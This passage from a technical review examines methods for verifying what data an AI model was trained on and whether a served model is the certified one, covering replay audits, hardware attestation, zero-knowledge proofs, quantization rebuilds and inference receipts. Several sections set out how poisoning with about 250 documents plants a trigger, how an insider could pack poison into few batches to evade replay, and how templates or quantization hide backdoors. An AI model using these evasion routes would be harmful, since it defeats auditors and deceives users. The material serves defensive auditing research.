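Even a perfectly secure program replays only some of the steps. If it replays each one with probability p, and the developer has altered k of them, the chance that it replays at least one altered step is

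1 − (1 − p)^k

| Altered steps | Chance of detection if p = 1% | Replay rate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 25 | 22% | 11% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 250 | 92% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 altered steps are as easy to find among 500,000 as among 5,000. The method is very good at finding large additions. The 50 million pirated documents contain about 50 billion tokens, which fill at least 12,500 batches, and the chance that replay misses all of them is practically zero. But a novel of 100,000 tokens fits into one batch of 4 million, and the chance of finding it there is 1%.

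The formula assumes that a replay always exposes an altered step. This is reasonable for ordinary training on undeclared data, which changes most of the weights and the optimizer state. Liu and Sharma found that detection rates in their tests closely matched the theory. Their proof guarantees less against an attacker who leaves the optimizer state correct and designs a change that the projection misses. The program can then detect the change only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. If the change affects 1% of the weights, the guaranteed chance of detecting each altered step falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the guaranteed chance of detecting at least one of 250 altered steps falls from 92% to about 2.5%.

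A developer could also repeat the run until the random selections miss every altered step. Liu and Sharma estimate that this would take 100 full runs on average, but that is right only for about 460 altered steps. With 250 it would take about 12 runs, and with one altered step the first run would probably pass. Their rules require the verifier to register each attempt and reject any that the developer abandons. The verifier should therefore ask how many attempts came before the successful one, though long training runs also crash for innocent reasons.

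### Poisoned documents, spread out or in one batch

Small additions matter because a few hundred documents can poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

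Liu and Sharma claim that an amount of altered data large enough for meaningful poisoning is almost certain to be detected, but in their tests they distributed the altered data evenly. If an insider scatters 250 undeclared documents at random over the example's 500,000 steps, nearly all land in different steps, and the chance of detection is 92%. The documents in the experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, about a tenth of one batch. If the insider puts them all in a single batch, the chance of detection is 1%.

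Poisoning through a single batch is the hardest arrangement to detect, but it isn't clear that it would work, and it may be the least effective. In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how densely they packed the poisoned documents. The documents made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch was poisoned. The attack needed more documents at higher densities. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A single batch provides only one, though they didn't test that case. Training on clean data afterwards also weakened the effect.

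Arrangements in between are a greater concern for a verifier. If 25 batches each contain ten of the documents, the poison makes up about 0.4% of each batch, far below the densities at which Souly and colleagues saw the attack weaken. The chance of detection is then 22%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 25 altered steps, the program would have to replay about 11% of the training run. The number of documents an attacker needs may not be exactly 250, because the example model reads about 14 times as much text per parameter as Souly and colleagues' did.

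## Checking without handing over the data

A verifier who repeats training has to see the documents. Liu and Sharma's signed chain avoids this, but it relies on a concealed program on the developer's machine. Two other methods also keep the documents from the verifier. In one, a trusted execution environment runs the training and signs a record of what it read and produced. In the other, the developer generates a zero-knowledge proof that it trained the model correctly. In both, a computer still reads the documents, but the verifier receives only the record or the proof.

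### An attested training run

A processor that supports trusted execution holds a signing key, which its owner isn't meant to be able to read and which the manufacturer certifies. With the example model, an attested run would go as follows:

1. The developer loads the training program into the environment, and the processor hashes it. This hash is the program's measurement.
2. The program reads the documents and settings, and hashes them as it reads.
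3. It trains the model.
4. It hashes the finished weights.
5. The processor signs the measurement together with the hashes of the data, settings and weights.

The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. She compares the data hash with the published dataset root, and the weight hash with the files she downloaded. She also compares the measurement with that of a program that she has examined or that someone she trusts has approved. As on AIBoMGen's platform, a developer who claims dataset D but trains on D* gets a record containing the hash of D*. Here, though, the signing key is inside the processor rather than with a platform operator.

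In the second step, if the program hashed the files and later read them again for training, the developer could swap them in between. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by changing the function that opens files, so that the hash covers the same bytes that training uses. Its measurement covers the training script, the machine-learning library and every other program file in the environment.

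The processor will sign for any program, including one that hashes D and then trains on something else, so someone has to read the code and publish a list of acceptable measurements. In Laminator, an endorser can certify which programs may make which claims, although the prototype uses a fixed list. The program must also use the same canonical form and tree that produced the published dataset root.

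### Tests on real hardware

Laminator uses SGX, Intel's technology for isolating a single program. Duddu and colleagues trained six models on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews, the smallest with 12,290 parameters and the largest with 14.7 million. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the running time, in a run that took only 11 seconds. For the largest model, they added 1.39 seconds to almost 11 hours. These figures exclude the time added by SGX itself, because the comparison runs also used it. All the training ran on an ordinary processor without a GPU. For a developer who accepts training inside SGX without a GPU, making the record adds little time. In the example, hashing 8 TB on one core would take about 2% as long as the 58 hours of training.

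Laminator can also sign facts about the data. In one test, it calculated the proportions of each race and sex in a dataset and signed them together with the dataset's hash. Duddu and colleagues say it can do the same for anything Python code can compute. This could help the novelist, who had trouble with absence proofs because they depend on exact matches. A search program in the environment could look for passages from her book, tolerate scanning errors, and sign the result together with the same dataset hash that appears in the training record.

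In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) use TDX, a newer Intel technology that isolates a whole virtual machine. Their system writes C2PA manifests and stores them in an extended version of Sigstore's public log. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through its earlier stages. They tested the system by fine-tuning the language model BERT and a program for ranking search results, with base models of about 2 billion parameters. In these tests, which they call preliminary, the system increased training time by less than 8%.

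Spoczynski and colleagues, who work at Intel, assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. They exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing. They also say that supporting GPU attestation remains difficult. They cite an earlier system by Chrapek and others that fine-tuned Llama 2 models in SGX and TDX with less than 10% overhead, so protected training isn't limited to very small models.

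*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and the startup Mithril Security. The demonstration uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that most servers already have, instead of a trusted execution environment. The TPM records hashes of the firmware and system files as the machine starts, and then of the training code, the data and the finished weights. This approach can cover machines with GPUs because the TPM records which software the machine loaded instead of isolating the computation.

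The demonstration covers only fine-tuning on public data, on machines rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Aguirre and Millet give no overhead figure, and they acknowledge that no third party has audited the system and that its robustness is untested. *AICert*, Mithril Security's product page for the software, nevertheless calls the certificate "irrefutable proof" and offers it as a way to prove that training used no copyrighted data. At most, the certificate shows which files the fine-tuning program read. Someone still has to search those files for copyrighted material, and the certificate doesn't cover the base model's training data.

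### Recording what happens during the run

Many attested systems measure a program only when it starts. *EXCLAVEFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a measurement reveals little about the finished model, since the data may not be on the machine yet. The measurement shows that the right program started, but not what the program read or produced. Laminator partly addresses this objection by signing the data and weight hashes at the end.

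Their second objection also applies to Laminator. SGX keeps its signing keys in the same kind of protected memory as the programs it isolates, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such memory. Anyone who obtains a key can sign a record for a training run that never happened.

Guo and colleagues propose an "exclave", an environment that prevents the machine's owner from altering a computation but doesn't try to hide the computation. Only the signing key has to stay secret, and a separate security processor holds it. An exclave suits a developer that trains on its own data, because the developer already has the documents and only the verifier needs protection from tampering. Guo and colleagues built the system for federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data.

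Every stage of the work produces a signed record with the hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. For a developer who filters a dataset and then trains on it, the records might contain:

- Filtering: input 3a…, code 77…, output c9…
- Training: inputs c9… and initial weights 10…, code 5e…, output f2…

An auditor starts with the hash of the finished weights, f2…, and matches each input with the output of an earlier stage. If the developer skips the filter, the training record contains 3a… instead of c9…. If the developer changes the dataset halfway through, the data hash differs between two training records. The auditor can find both faults without seeing any documents.

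In one test, four participants with one GPU each trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in 11,897 seconds, compared with 10,721 seconds without protection. Throughput fell by less than 12% for all six models tested. Filtering out toxic text beforehand, with a signed record of the filtering, added about 2% to the GPT-2 run. Checking simulated records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds took the auditor 19 seconds.

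Guo and colleagues emulated these exclaves, because a real one requires a change to the firmware of AMD's processors that only AMD can make. Their signing software runs on the main processor, where it shares parts such as caches with programs that an attacker may control. They consider the emulation's guarantees slightly weaker than a real exclave's and expect the real version to run at a similar speed.

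### Spot-checking ordinary GPUs

GPUs do most of the computation in training, and many have no trusted execution environment. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's A100 has none and that the newer H100 loses substantial time encrypting the data that moves in and out. In Guo and colleagues' GPT-2 test, using protected machines with H100s reduced throughput by only about 4%, but each participant used a single GPU. Training one large model across many GPUs moves far more data between them.

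Ge and colleagues leave the GPU unprotected and use a trusted execution environment on the main processor to check its work. They study differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can affect a model. It caps each record's contribution to an update of the weights and then adds random noise. Since the noise makes the model less accurate, a company may be tempted to leave it out and still claim to have used it. Their system handles each step as follows:

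1. The GPU computes the capped update for a batch and commits to it.
2. The environment rejects the update if it is larger than the cap allows.
3. The environment then secretly decides, with probability p, whether to check the update.
4. If it does, it loads the same batch, recomputes the update and compares the two.
5. It adds the noise itself and adjusts its own copy of the weights.

As in Liu and Sharma's system, the choice of which steps to check comes too late for the company to cheat only on unchecked ones. At the main setting of p = 10%, the chance of missing all of 50 false updates is about 0.5%, but the chance of missing a single false update is 90%.

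The GPU and the main processor also round differently. Ge and colleagues add up the differences found in checked steps and stop the run if the total passes a limit, whereas Proof-of-Learning allows a fixed tolerance at every step. If one difference is unusually large, the environment repeats the calculation at higher precision. It then either rejects the update or counts it as one of a limited number of exceptions.

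On language-model fine-tuning tasks, the system took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary differentially private training on GPUs. Doing all the work in the environment on the main processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. A processor nine times slower than the GPU is just fast enough to recompute 10% of the steps while the GPU keeps training. Keeping up with the example's 1,000 GPUs would require many more processors or a much lower checking rate.

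Ge and colleagues set the checking rate on the assumption that fewer than 50 false steps do little harm. They tested three attacks meant to make the model more accurate, and 50 false steps raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the sixth. But by their worst-case calculation, privacy protection could weaken by a factor of hundreds if the company aimed every false step at exposing one person. The three attacks also weren't designed to teach the model a particular text or a backdoor, which matters more to someone checking training data. To use the method with a dataset hash, the environment would also have to check every record it loads against the published root.

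### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't rely on a secret key in a processor. The developer commits to the data and the initial weights, and then expresses each training step as equations that hold only if the calculation is correct. Take a model with one weight, w, that predicts y by multiplying w by x. The current weight is 3, and the next record has x = 2 and y = 10. The step finds the error, multiplies it by x, and subtracts a tenth of the result from the weight:

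- Prediction: p = w·x = 6
- Error: e = p − y = −4
- Gradient: g = e·x = −8
- New weight: 10w′ = 10w − g = 38, so w′ = 3.8

The developer proves that it has values that satisfy all four equations, that the record (x, y) is in the committed dataset, and that w and w′ match the commitments to the weights before and after the step. The verifier learns none of the values. If the developer had instead trained on a record with y = 12, the new weight would be 4.2. The developer couldn't prove that this weight came from the committed record, because 10w′ would be 42 instead of 38. The next step starts from w′, so the proofs form a chain from the initial weights to the final ones.

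A single step of the example run takes about 1.7 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. The equations also require exact arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas GPUs round their results. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) object in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that earlier systems therefore prove a converted version of the model, not the computation the GPU performed. A developer who trained on GPUs in the usual way would get slightly different weights from those in the proof.

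### What the proofs have cost

Proofs for whole training runs are practical only for small models. Duddu and colleagues cite a 2023 system by Sanjam Garg and others that proves the training of logistic regression, a simple statistical model with roughly one weight per attribute of the data. The system took 72 seconds to train and prove a single pass through about 262,000 records with 1,024 attributes each.

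Proofs take much more computation for neural networks. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a system called zkDL can handle image classifiers with tens of millions of parameters. Ge and colleagues report that proving differentially private training can take over 1,000 times as long as the training, even with only 10 million parameters. For training at the largest scale, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Mauricio Baker and others, who estimate an overhead of about 500,000 times. At that rate, the 58 hours of training in the example would become about 3,300 years.

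Fine-tuning is easier to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, it proves each step in about 250 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take about 69 hours, which a developer might accept for a model used in medicine or banking.

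### A proposal for large models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to avoid most of this cost by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run. Their procedure has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the dataset root, the root of the initial weights and a private description of the training step.
2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots over intermediate results in every layer of the network and add them to a chain of hashes. An auditor's device on the network cables also hashes the messages between machines.
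3. Once part of the chain is final, the auditor picks a step, a part of the network and some random entries in its results.
4. The developer repeats that step on its own GPUs and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed data and weights. Where they were sent over the network, they must also match the auditor's hashes.

The proof program only checks the chosen entries, so by their estimate it needs about 100,000 times less computation than repeating the whole step inside the proof. It handles rounding by splitting each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and writing the GPU's rounding rule as equations. One multiplication and one addition together take about 90 equations.

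If an error affects 1% of the entries, checking 4,605 of them misses it with a probability of about 1 in 10^20. If it affects one entry in a million, the chance of finding it is about 0.5%. Training on a substituted document normally changes most of the gradients, so the check should expose the substitution if the auditor picks the step where it happened. As with random replay, the greater difficulty is that the auditor may not pick that step.

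The developer must also be able to reproduce each chosen step exactly. For the example model, saving the weights after every step would take 7 petabytes. Under the proposal, the developer instead saves the weights from only the most recent steps, for instance the last 100 (1.4 TB here), and recreates earlier weights from checkpoints.

Nobody has built the complete system, and many of its headline numbers are estimates:

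| | Reported from runs on GPUs | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% extra, for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | The same range for a 405-billion-parameter model |
| Hashing intermediate results | Up to about 3.5% extra with the current routine | 0.5% to 1.5% with a better one |
| Total cost to the developer | None | About 2% to 10% of the training budget |
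| Size of the final proof | None | About 200 KB |
| Time until a usable prototype | None | About 36 months |

The reported figures concern the preparations for a proof, but the proof itself is the riskiest part. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change, for a model with a million or more parameters. This conflicts with their own descriptions of zkDL and VeriLoRA, unless they mean a proof of the GPU's actual rounded arithmetic. They concede that a fundamental obstacle to such a proof would force them to redesign the whole protocol.

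When developers split individual layers across GPUs, as they often do with large models, the existing ways to make the results repeatable reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The proposal also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training in several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

The proposal relies on the auditor's network devices as well as on mathematics, because without them a developer could invent a consistent set of records for a computation that never took place. The devices have to be physical equipment that the auditor controls or, as a weaker substitute, network cards that sign their own reports.

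### Proving that every record was authorised

The absence proofs described earlier show that a novel isn't in a committed dataset, but not that the developer trained only on that dataset. A proof of training can close this gap. Suppose a data trust publishes the Merkle root of all the documents it has licensed. For every document in every training step, the developer proves that an inclusion proof leads to that root, without revealing which document was used. If the proof covers the whole run, the developer cannot have trained on a pirated novel unless it was among the trust's documents. This addresses recall, which is whether the developer has disclosed all its data.

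The membership check is a very small part of the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1,500 equations per document for a tree with 30 levels. One step of the example run uses about 4,000 documents, so their inclusion proofs need about 6 million equations. Proving all the arithmetic in the same step would need more than 7 × 10^18 equations, at 90 for each multiplication and addition.

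The figure of 1,500 equations is for a tree built with Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs. SHA-256 needs about 7,500 equations for every 64-byte block. Each node in the tree takes two blocks, so an inclusion proof with 31 levels needs about 465,000 equations, roughly 300 times as many. A developer who expects to make such proofs could publish a Poseidon root beside the SHA-256 root. An auditor or a trusted execution environment would then have to confirm once that both roots cover the same documents.

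Someone also has to inspect the authorised list, because a document on it may contain the novel under another title. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, in which the developer commits in advance to a limit on the share of documents that a public classifier flags, and later proves on a random sample that the dataset stays within that limit. Their proposal also uses membership proofs at the start of training, when the auditor picks random records and the developer proves that it carried out one full training step on them.

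### Which method to use

Only trusted execution environments are close to practical today for a model as large as the example. Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust, but so far they suit only small models and short fine-tuning jobs.

| | Trusted execution environment | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier has to trust | The manufacturer, the secrecy of the signing key and the approved training program | The proof system and the program that checks the steps; for the 2026 proposal, also the network devices |
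| Cost in published tests | Under 15% in most tests, or 8 to 9 times as long without GPUs | Can exceed 1,000 times for a model with 10 million parameters |
| Largest models | Fine-tuning of Llama 2 models | Single fine-tuning steps at 13 billion parameters |
| What the record or proof covers | The computation as the hardware ran it | Usually a converted version of the model |
| Undeclared earlier training | Missed, unless the record covers the initial weights | Missed, unless the proof covers the initial weights |

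The hardware method's main weakness is that one leaked key can make false records look genuine. A verifier can limit the damage by accepting only records that the developer entered in a public log when training ended. If the key leaks later, nobody can use it to backdate a record.

Neither method automatically closes the loophole in AIBoMGen, where a developer trains on D* elsewhere and then does a short recorded run on D. Publishing the root of the initial weights commits the developer to those weights but doesn't show that they were random. To close the loophole, the environment or the proof program would have to generate the initial weights itself, for example from the dataset-derived seed.

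For fine-tuning, the verifier instead needs a record of the base model's training, and Atlas and ExclaveFL can link such records. If the base model has no record, the evidence goes back only to the fine-tuning.

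## Checking that the served model is the certified one

Even good evidence that the example model's weights came from the claimed data covers only the certified weights, the particular set of 7 billion numbers to which the developer attached the dataset root. The model people use may have different weights, because someone has since compressed or retrained it, or because the operator has replaced it. If users download the model, a verifier can try to trace their file back to the certified weights. If they query it over the internet, she has no file to trace and has to rely on signed receipts or the model's answers.

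### How weights change after release

Four kinds of change are common:

- Quantization, as described earlier, stores each weight with fewer bits.
- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data.
- Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software adds to the base model.

Quantization, fine-tuning and merging produce a new file with a new hash. But an adapter can stay in a separate file, so the base model's hash still matches even though the model answers differently. The chat template, which formats a user's message for the model, causes the same problem. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite two attacks that plant hidden behaviour in the template without changing the weights. The verifier therefore has to check the hash of everything the software loads.

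The chain of signed manifests described earlier can record such changes. For a model that has gone through three of them, the records might contain:

- Training: dataset root 7af3…, output d15a…
- Fine-tuning: weights d15a…, 20,000 medical questions with root b2e4…, code and settings, output 90d1…
- Merging: weights 90d1… and e6f0… in equal shares, output 4a7b…
- Quantization: weights 4a7b…, four bits per weight, output c83e…

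A user who has the file c83e… can follow the hashes back to the dataset root 7af3…. The hashes also lead to e6f0…, a model from another developer who published no record for it. The two dataset roots therefore cover only part of the data behind her file, and the novelist's book may have come in through e6f0….

The chain also breaks if someone signs a false entry, such as one that lists d15a… as the starting point of a model that began from other weights. To test an entry, the verifier has to repeat the step it describes. Averaging two models takes little computing power, and the re-execution methods described earlier apply to fine-tuning. Quantization is harder to repeat than averaging because the usual records leave out settings that change the result.

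### Rebuilding a quantized model

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026. GGUF is a format for running quantized models on one's own computer. Of the 200 repositories, 198 contained weights, and in all 198 cases the publisher had not recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantization and get the same file, bit for bit.

No repository fully described the build environment, which includes the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the quantization program. GGUF has no field for this information, and only 19 model cards named the version of llama.cpp, the quantization program. Secrecy was a smaller obstacle, since the original weights and any calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of the repositories.

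A missing record doesn't make a file impossible to rebuild. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. The models had 0.8 to 7 billion parameters, and each came in a four-bit and an eight-bit version. The researchers compared only the weights, because the program can write the name of a local folder into the rest of the file. The number of exact matches depended on the information they used:

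| Information used | x86 processor | ARM processor |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and the files it names | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Also the number format of each array | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Also a compiler setting that turns off "contraction" | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The number formats matter because a label such as "four-bit" is only approximate. The publisher had stored some of the model's weight arrays with more bits, and the card didn't list which ones. Liu and Tsai copied the formats from the header of the published file. For the smallest model, they tried to rebuild all 23 published versions. None matched when they used only the card, but all 23 matched on x86 when they also used the formats.

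Contraction means doing two operations at once and rounding only the final result. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. With contraction, it gets 1.69 − 1.6 = 0.09. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1. In the tests, the ARM compiler used contraction by default, and the x86 compiler did not.

Such a small difference can change the stored weights. The program divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a short code, which is multiplied by the block's scale. With a scale of 0.1, for example, the code 7 stands for 0.7. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error, and when two scales are almost equally good, the rounding determines which one it picks. A different scale changes the codes in that block.

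Turning contraction off removed these differences in a separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. By default, only one of four number formats gave the same results on both types of processor, but all four did with contraction off. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity for one model, one format and one collection of text. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made contraction off its default.

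The setting doesn't make every file match. The one that never matched was a four-bit model made with an older version of llama.cpp, whose output also depends on which processor instructions the program uses. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the one the publisher used.

They also couldn't recreate the calibration file, which the publisher makes by running the model on sample text to find which weights matter most. They had the same text and program version, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, yet quantizing with their own calibration file changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays. A publisher who wants others to rebuild a model therefore has to supply the calibration file itself and put its hash in the manifest.

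### Why a signature on the quantized file isn't enough

A publisher's signature on a quantized file shows who published the file, but not that it came from the certified weights. The publisher is usually someone other than the developer, and a dishonest publisher can sign a file with a planted backdoor. To connect the file to the certified weights, someone has to quantize those weights again and compare the result with the file.

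An approximate match leaves room for tampering that an exact rebuild would always expose. Liu and Tsai found that a verifier who doesn't know the build environment must tolerate so many innocent differences that about 2 million small, scattered changes to the 1.5-billion-parameter model would go undetected. A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. By slightly changing the numbers the model stores for a single word, they made it complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the change. The same method worked on a second prompt and failed on a third.

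Rebuilding only a sample of the file saves little effort when few blocks have changed. The example model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If someone has altered 100 of them, the verifier needs to rebuild about 810,000 randomly chosen blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the manifest has only a single hash of the original weights, she also has to download all 14 GB of those weights to check them, so she may as well rebuild the whole file.

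Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest containing the hash of the original weights, the number formats, the calibration file, the build environment, and other parts such as the chat template. Independent volunteers would repeat the quantization and publish matches and mismatches in an append-only log, where ordinary users could look up the result. Sharif's proposed chain of records includes hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization program, and limits on the error in each layer. A verifier with a different processor can't work out from the program's hash how to build an equivalent program, and a targeted change can stay within the error limits. For quantization methods that run on GPUs, which the study didn't test, verifiers may have to rely on a record from a trusted execution environment instead of repeating the quantization.

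An exact match does not show whether the original weights are safe. Liu and Tsai cite earlier research in which attackers prepared full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them. Honest quantization activates the attack, so every volunteer's rebuild still matches. Anyone who tests a model for harmful behaviour should therefore test the quantized version too.

### Signed receipts for single answers

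A company that runs a model behind an interface can change it without publishing a file. One remedy is a signed receipt for each answer. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, describes a format for receipts from a program inside a trusted execution environment. It is an Internet-Draft, like Sharif's proposal, and dates from July 2026. With such a receipt, a user could make four checks:

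1. She sends a random number with her question and looks for it in the receipt. This stops the operator from reusing an old one.
2. She hashes her question and the answer, and compares both with the hashes in the receipt.
3. She compares the model hash in the receipt with the one in the developer's manifest.
4. She obtains the processor's attestation and checks that it covers both the key that signed the receipt and a program she has reason to trust.

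The fourth check matters most because, without it, an operator could run any model and write the certified hash into the receipt. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another draft, doesn't cover the environment that ran the model, so its receipts alone can't support this check.

Even with a valid attestation, the model hash identifies only the files, not the computation. Tsyrulnikov notes that software may quantize the weights while loading them, and that the hash alone doesn't prove the program loaded those files. As with attested training, someone has to confirm that the program hashes the weights it runs. The receipt also covers only the main processor. A model of the example's size would normally run on GPUs, which need a separate attestation.

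Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, produced receipts on three cloud platforms in February 2026 and calls its software a demonstration. The software performs the complete fourth check only on Amazon's Nitro platform. The draft gives no error rates. Signature verification either passes or fails, so the risk comes from a leaked key, faulty hardware or a program that reports false information.

### Comparing the answers with a copy of the weights

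If the operator provides no receipts, a verifier who has the certified weights can run them herself and compare her outputs with the service's. Chan and colleagues suggested this in 2023 for their data trust. The verifier sends secret inputs, preferably unlike anything in the training data, and asks for the served model's probabilities for possible next tokens. If her own copy gives a token a probability of 3.1% and the service gives it 3.0%, the difference may be hardware noise. If the service gives it 9%, it is probably running something other than the certified model.

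Chan and colleagues didn't test the method or measure its error rates. The same weights can give slightly different probabilities on different machines, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 study of model substitution, compares such probabilities across environments. Operators may also add noise or a watermark to make their models harder to copy, and Chan and colleagues would require them to disclose how they do this. Chan and colleagues see little that a verifier could do if only the developer has the weights.

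Many interfaces return only text. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for that case, in which the verifier needs a copy of the claimed model to calculate how likely each returned answer is. An honest operator may shift these likelihoods by choosing a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. A substitute model tends to produce some answers that are unusual for the claimed model at any temperature, so the test checks for these.

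The researchers tried the test on 26 honest services that ran one of two open models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each service. They then simulated a fraud that is harder to detect, in which only 10% of the answers come from a substitute model. In 13 of 16 settings, the test detected this at least 69% of the time. A 6.9% false-alarm rate is too high to justify an accusation. If the verifier requires alarms in two independent tests, the rate falls to about 0.5%, but her chance of catching the fraud may fall from 69% to 48%.

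### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs the training data in the order it was used, but not the model's weights. Like the work of Choi and colleagues, it relies on fading memorisation, in which a finished model predicts documents from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the documents before training, an unrelated model should not show this pattern.

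The verifier samples passages from the training data and asks the served model how likely it finds each one. She then calculates the rank correlation ρ between likelihood and position in training. Suppose five passages stand at positions 1 to 5, and the model ranks their likelihoods 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, where 5 is the most likely. The ranks differ from the positions by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 4, so

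ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8

Real correlations are much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the verifier needs many passages. For n passages, she calculates

t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

and looks up the p-value, the chance that an unrelated model would produce a correlation at least this strong. A p-value of 1 in 100 million requires t of about 5.6. With ρ = 0.1 that takes about 3,100 passages, or 200,000 tokens at 64 tokens each. With ρ = 0.01 it takes about 100 times as many. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduced the number of tokens by roughly a factor of ten by subtracting the likelihoods from an unrelated reference model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

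The tests covered over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was around 1 in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. The three clearest misses were small Pythia models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The verifier can set the rate of false matches by choosing a cutoff for the p-value. If she accepts only p-values below 1 in 10,000, an unrelated model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. Low p-values were also possible when the interface returned only text.

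If the verifier can't query the model and has only found text, the test becomes much harder. One version counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data. It needed about 1.3 million tokens to reach a median p-value of 0.025 for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Another version repeats the last part of training on reshuffled data and checks whether the original model fits the text unusually well. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but the p-value was above 0.06 in a quarter of the trials.

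The test can also expose a false description of the training data. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use, lists a deduplicated version of the dataset as its training data. But the model's likelihoods followed the order of the original dataset, with a p-value of 10^−60. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that the developers very probably trained it on the original. They did not need a second training run or the developers' checkpoints.

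A dishonest developer could take any dataset, sort the documents by how well the finished model predicts them, and present the result as the training order. The verifier should therefore accept only an order that the developer committed to before training or that follows from the dataset-derived seed. Developers who won't release all their data could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

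A match shows that the served model descends from the certified training run, but its weights may differ from the certified ones. If an operator fine-tuned the certified model on pirated novels, it would probably still pass. The 50 million pirated documents in the earlier example wouldn't remove the pattern either, because the declared documents would still appear in their declared order. Comparing probabilities is better for finding recent changes.

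| Method | What the verifier needs | What a pass shows | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | Receipt, attestation, trusted program and certified hash | An approved program signed for this answer and this model hash | None published |
| Comparing probabilities | Certified weights and an interface that returns probabilities | The served model behaves like the certified one | Not measured |
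| API-TAIL | The claimed model's weights and text answers | No sign of another model in the answers | Up to 6.9% false alarms; at least 69% detection in 13 of 16 settings |
| Training order | Ordered training data, and probabilities or text | The served model descends from the certified run | The verifier sets the rate of false matches; six weak results in over 40 models |

A verifier who tests a model by asking it questions checks only the answers she receives. An operator who recognises her can send her questions to the certified model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Long extracts from training data and strings of random characters are easy to recognise, so she should spread them over many ordinary accounts and mix them with normal questions. Switching other users to a cheaper model doesn't work with receipts, because each user can check the receipt for her own answer.

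## Refusing to load a model when the operator cooperates

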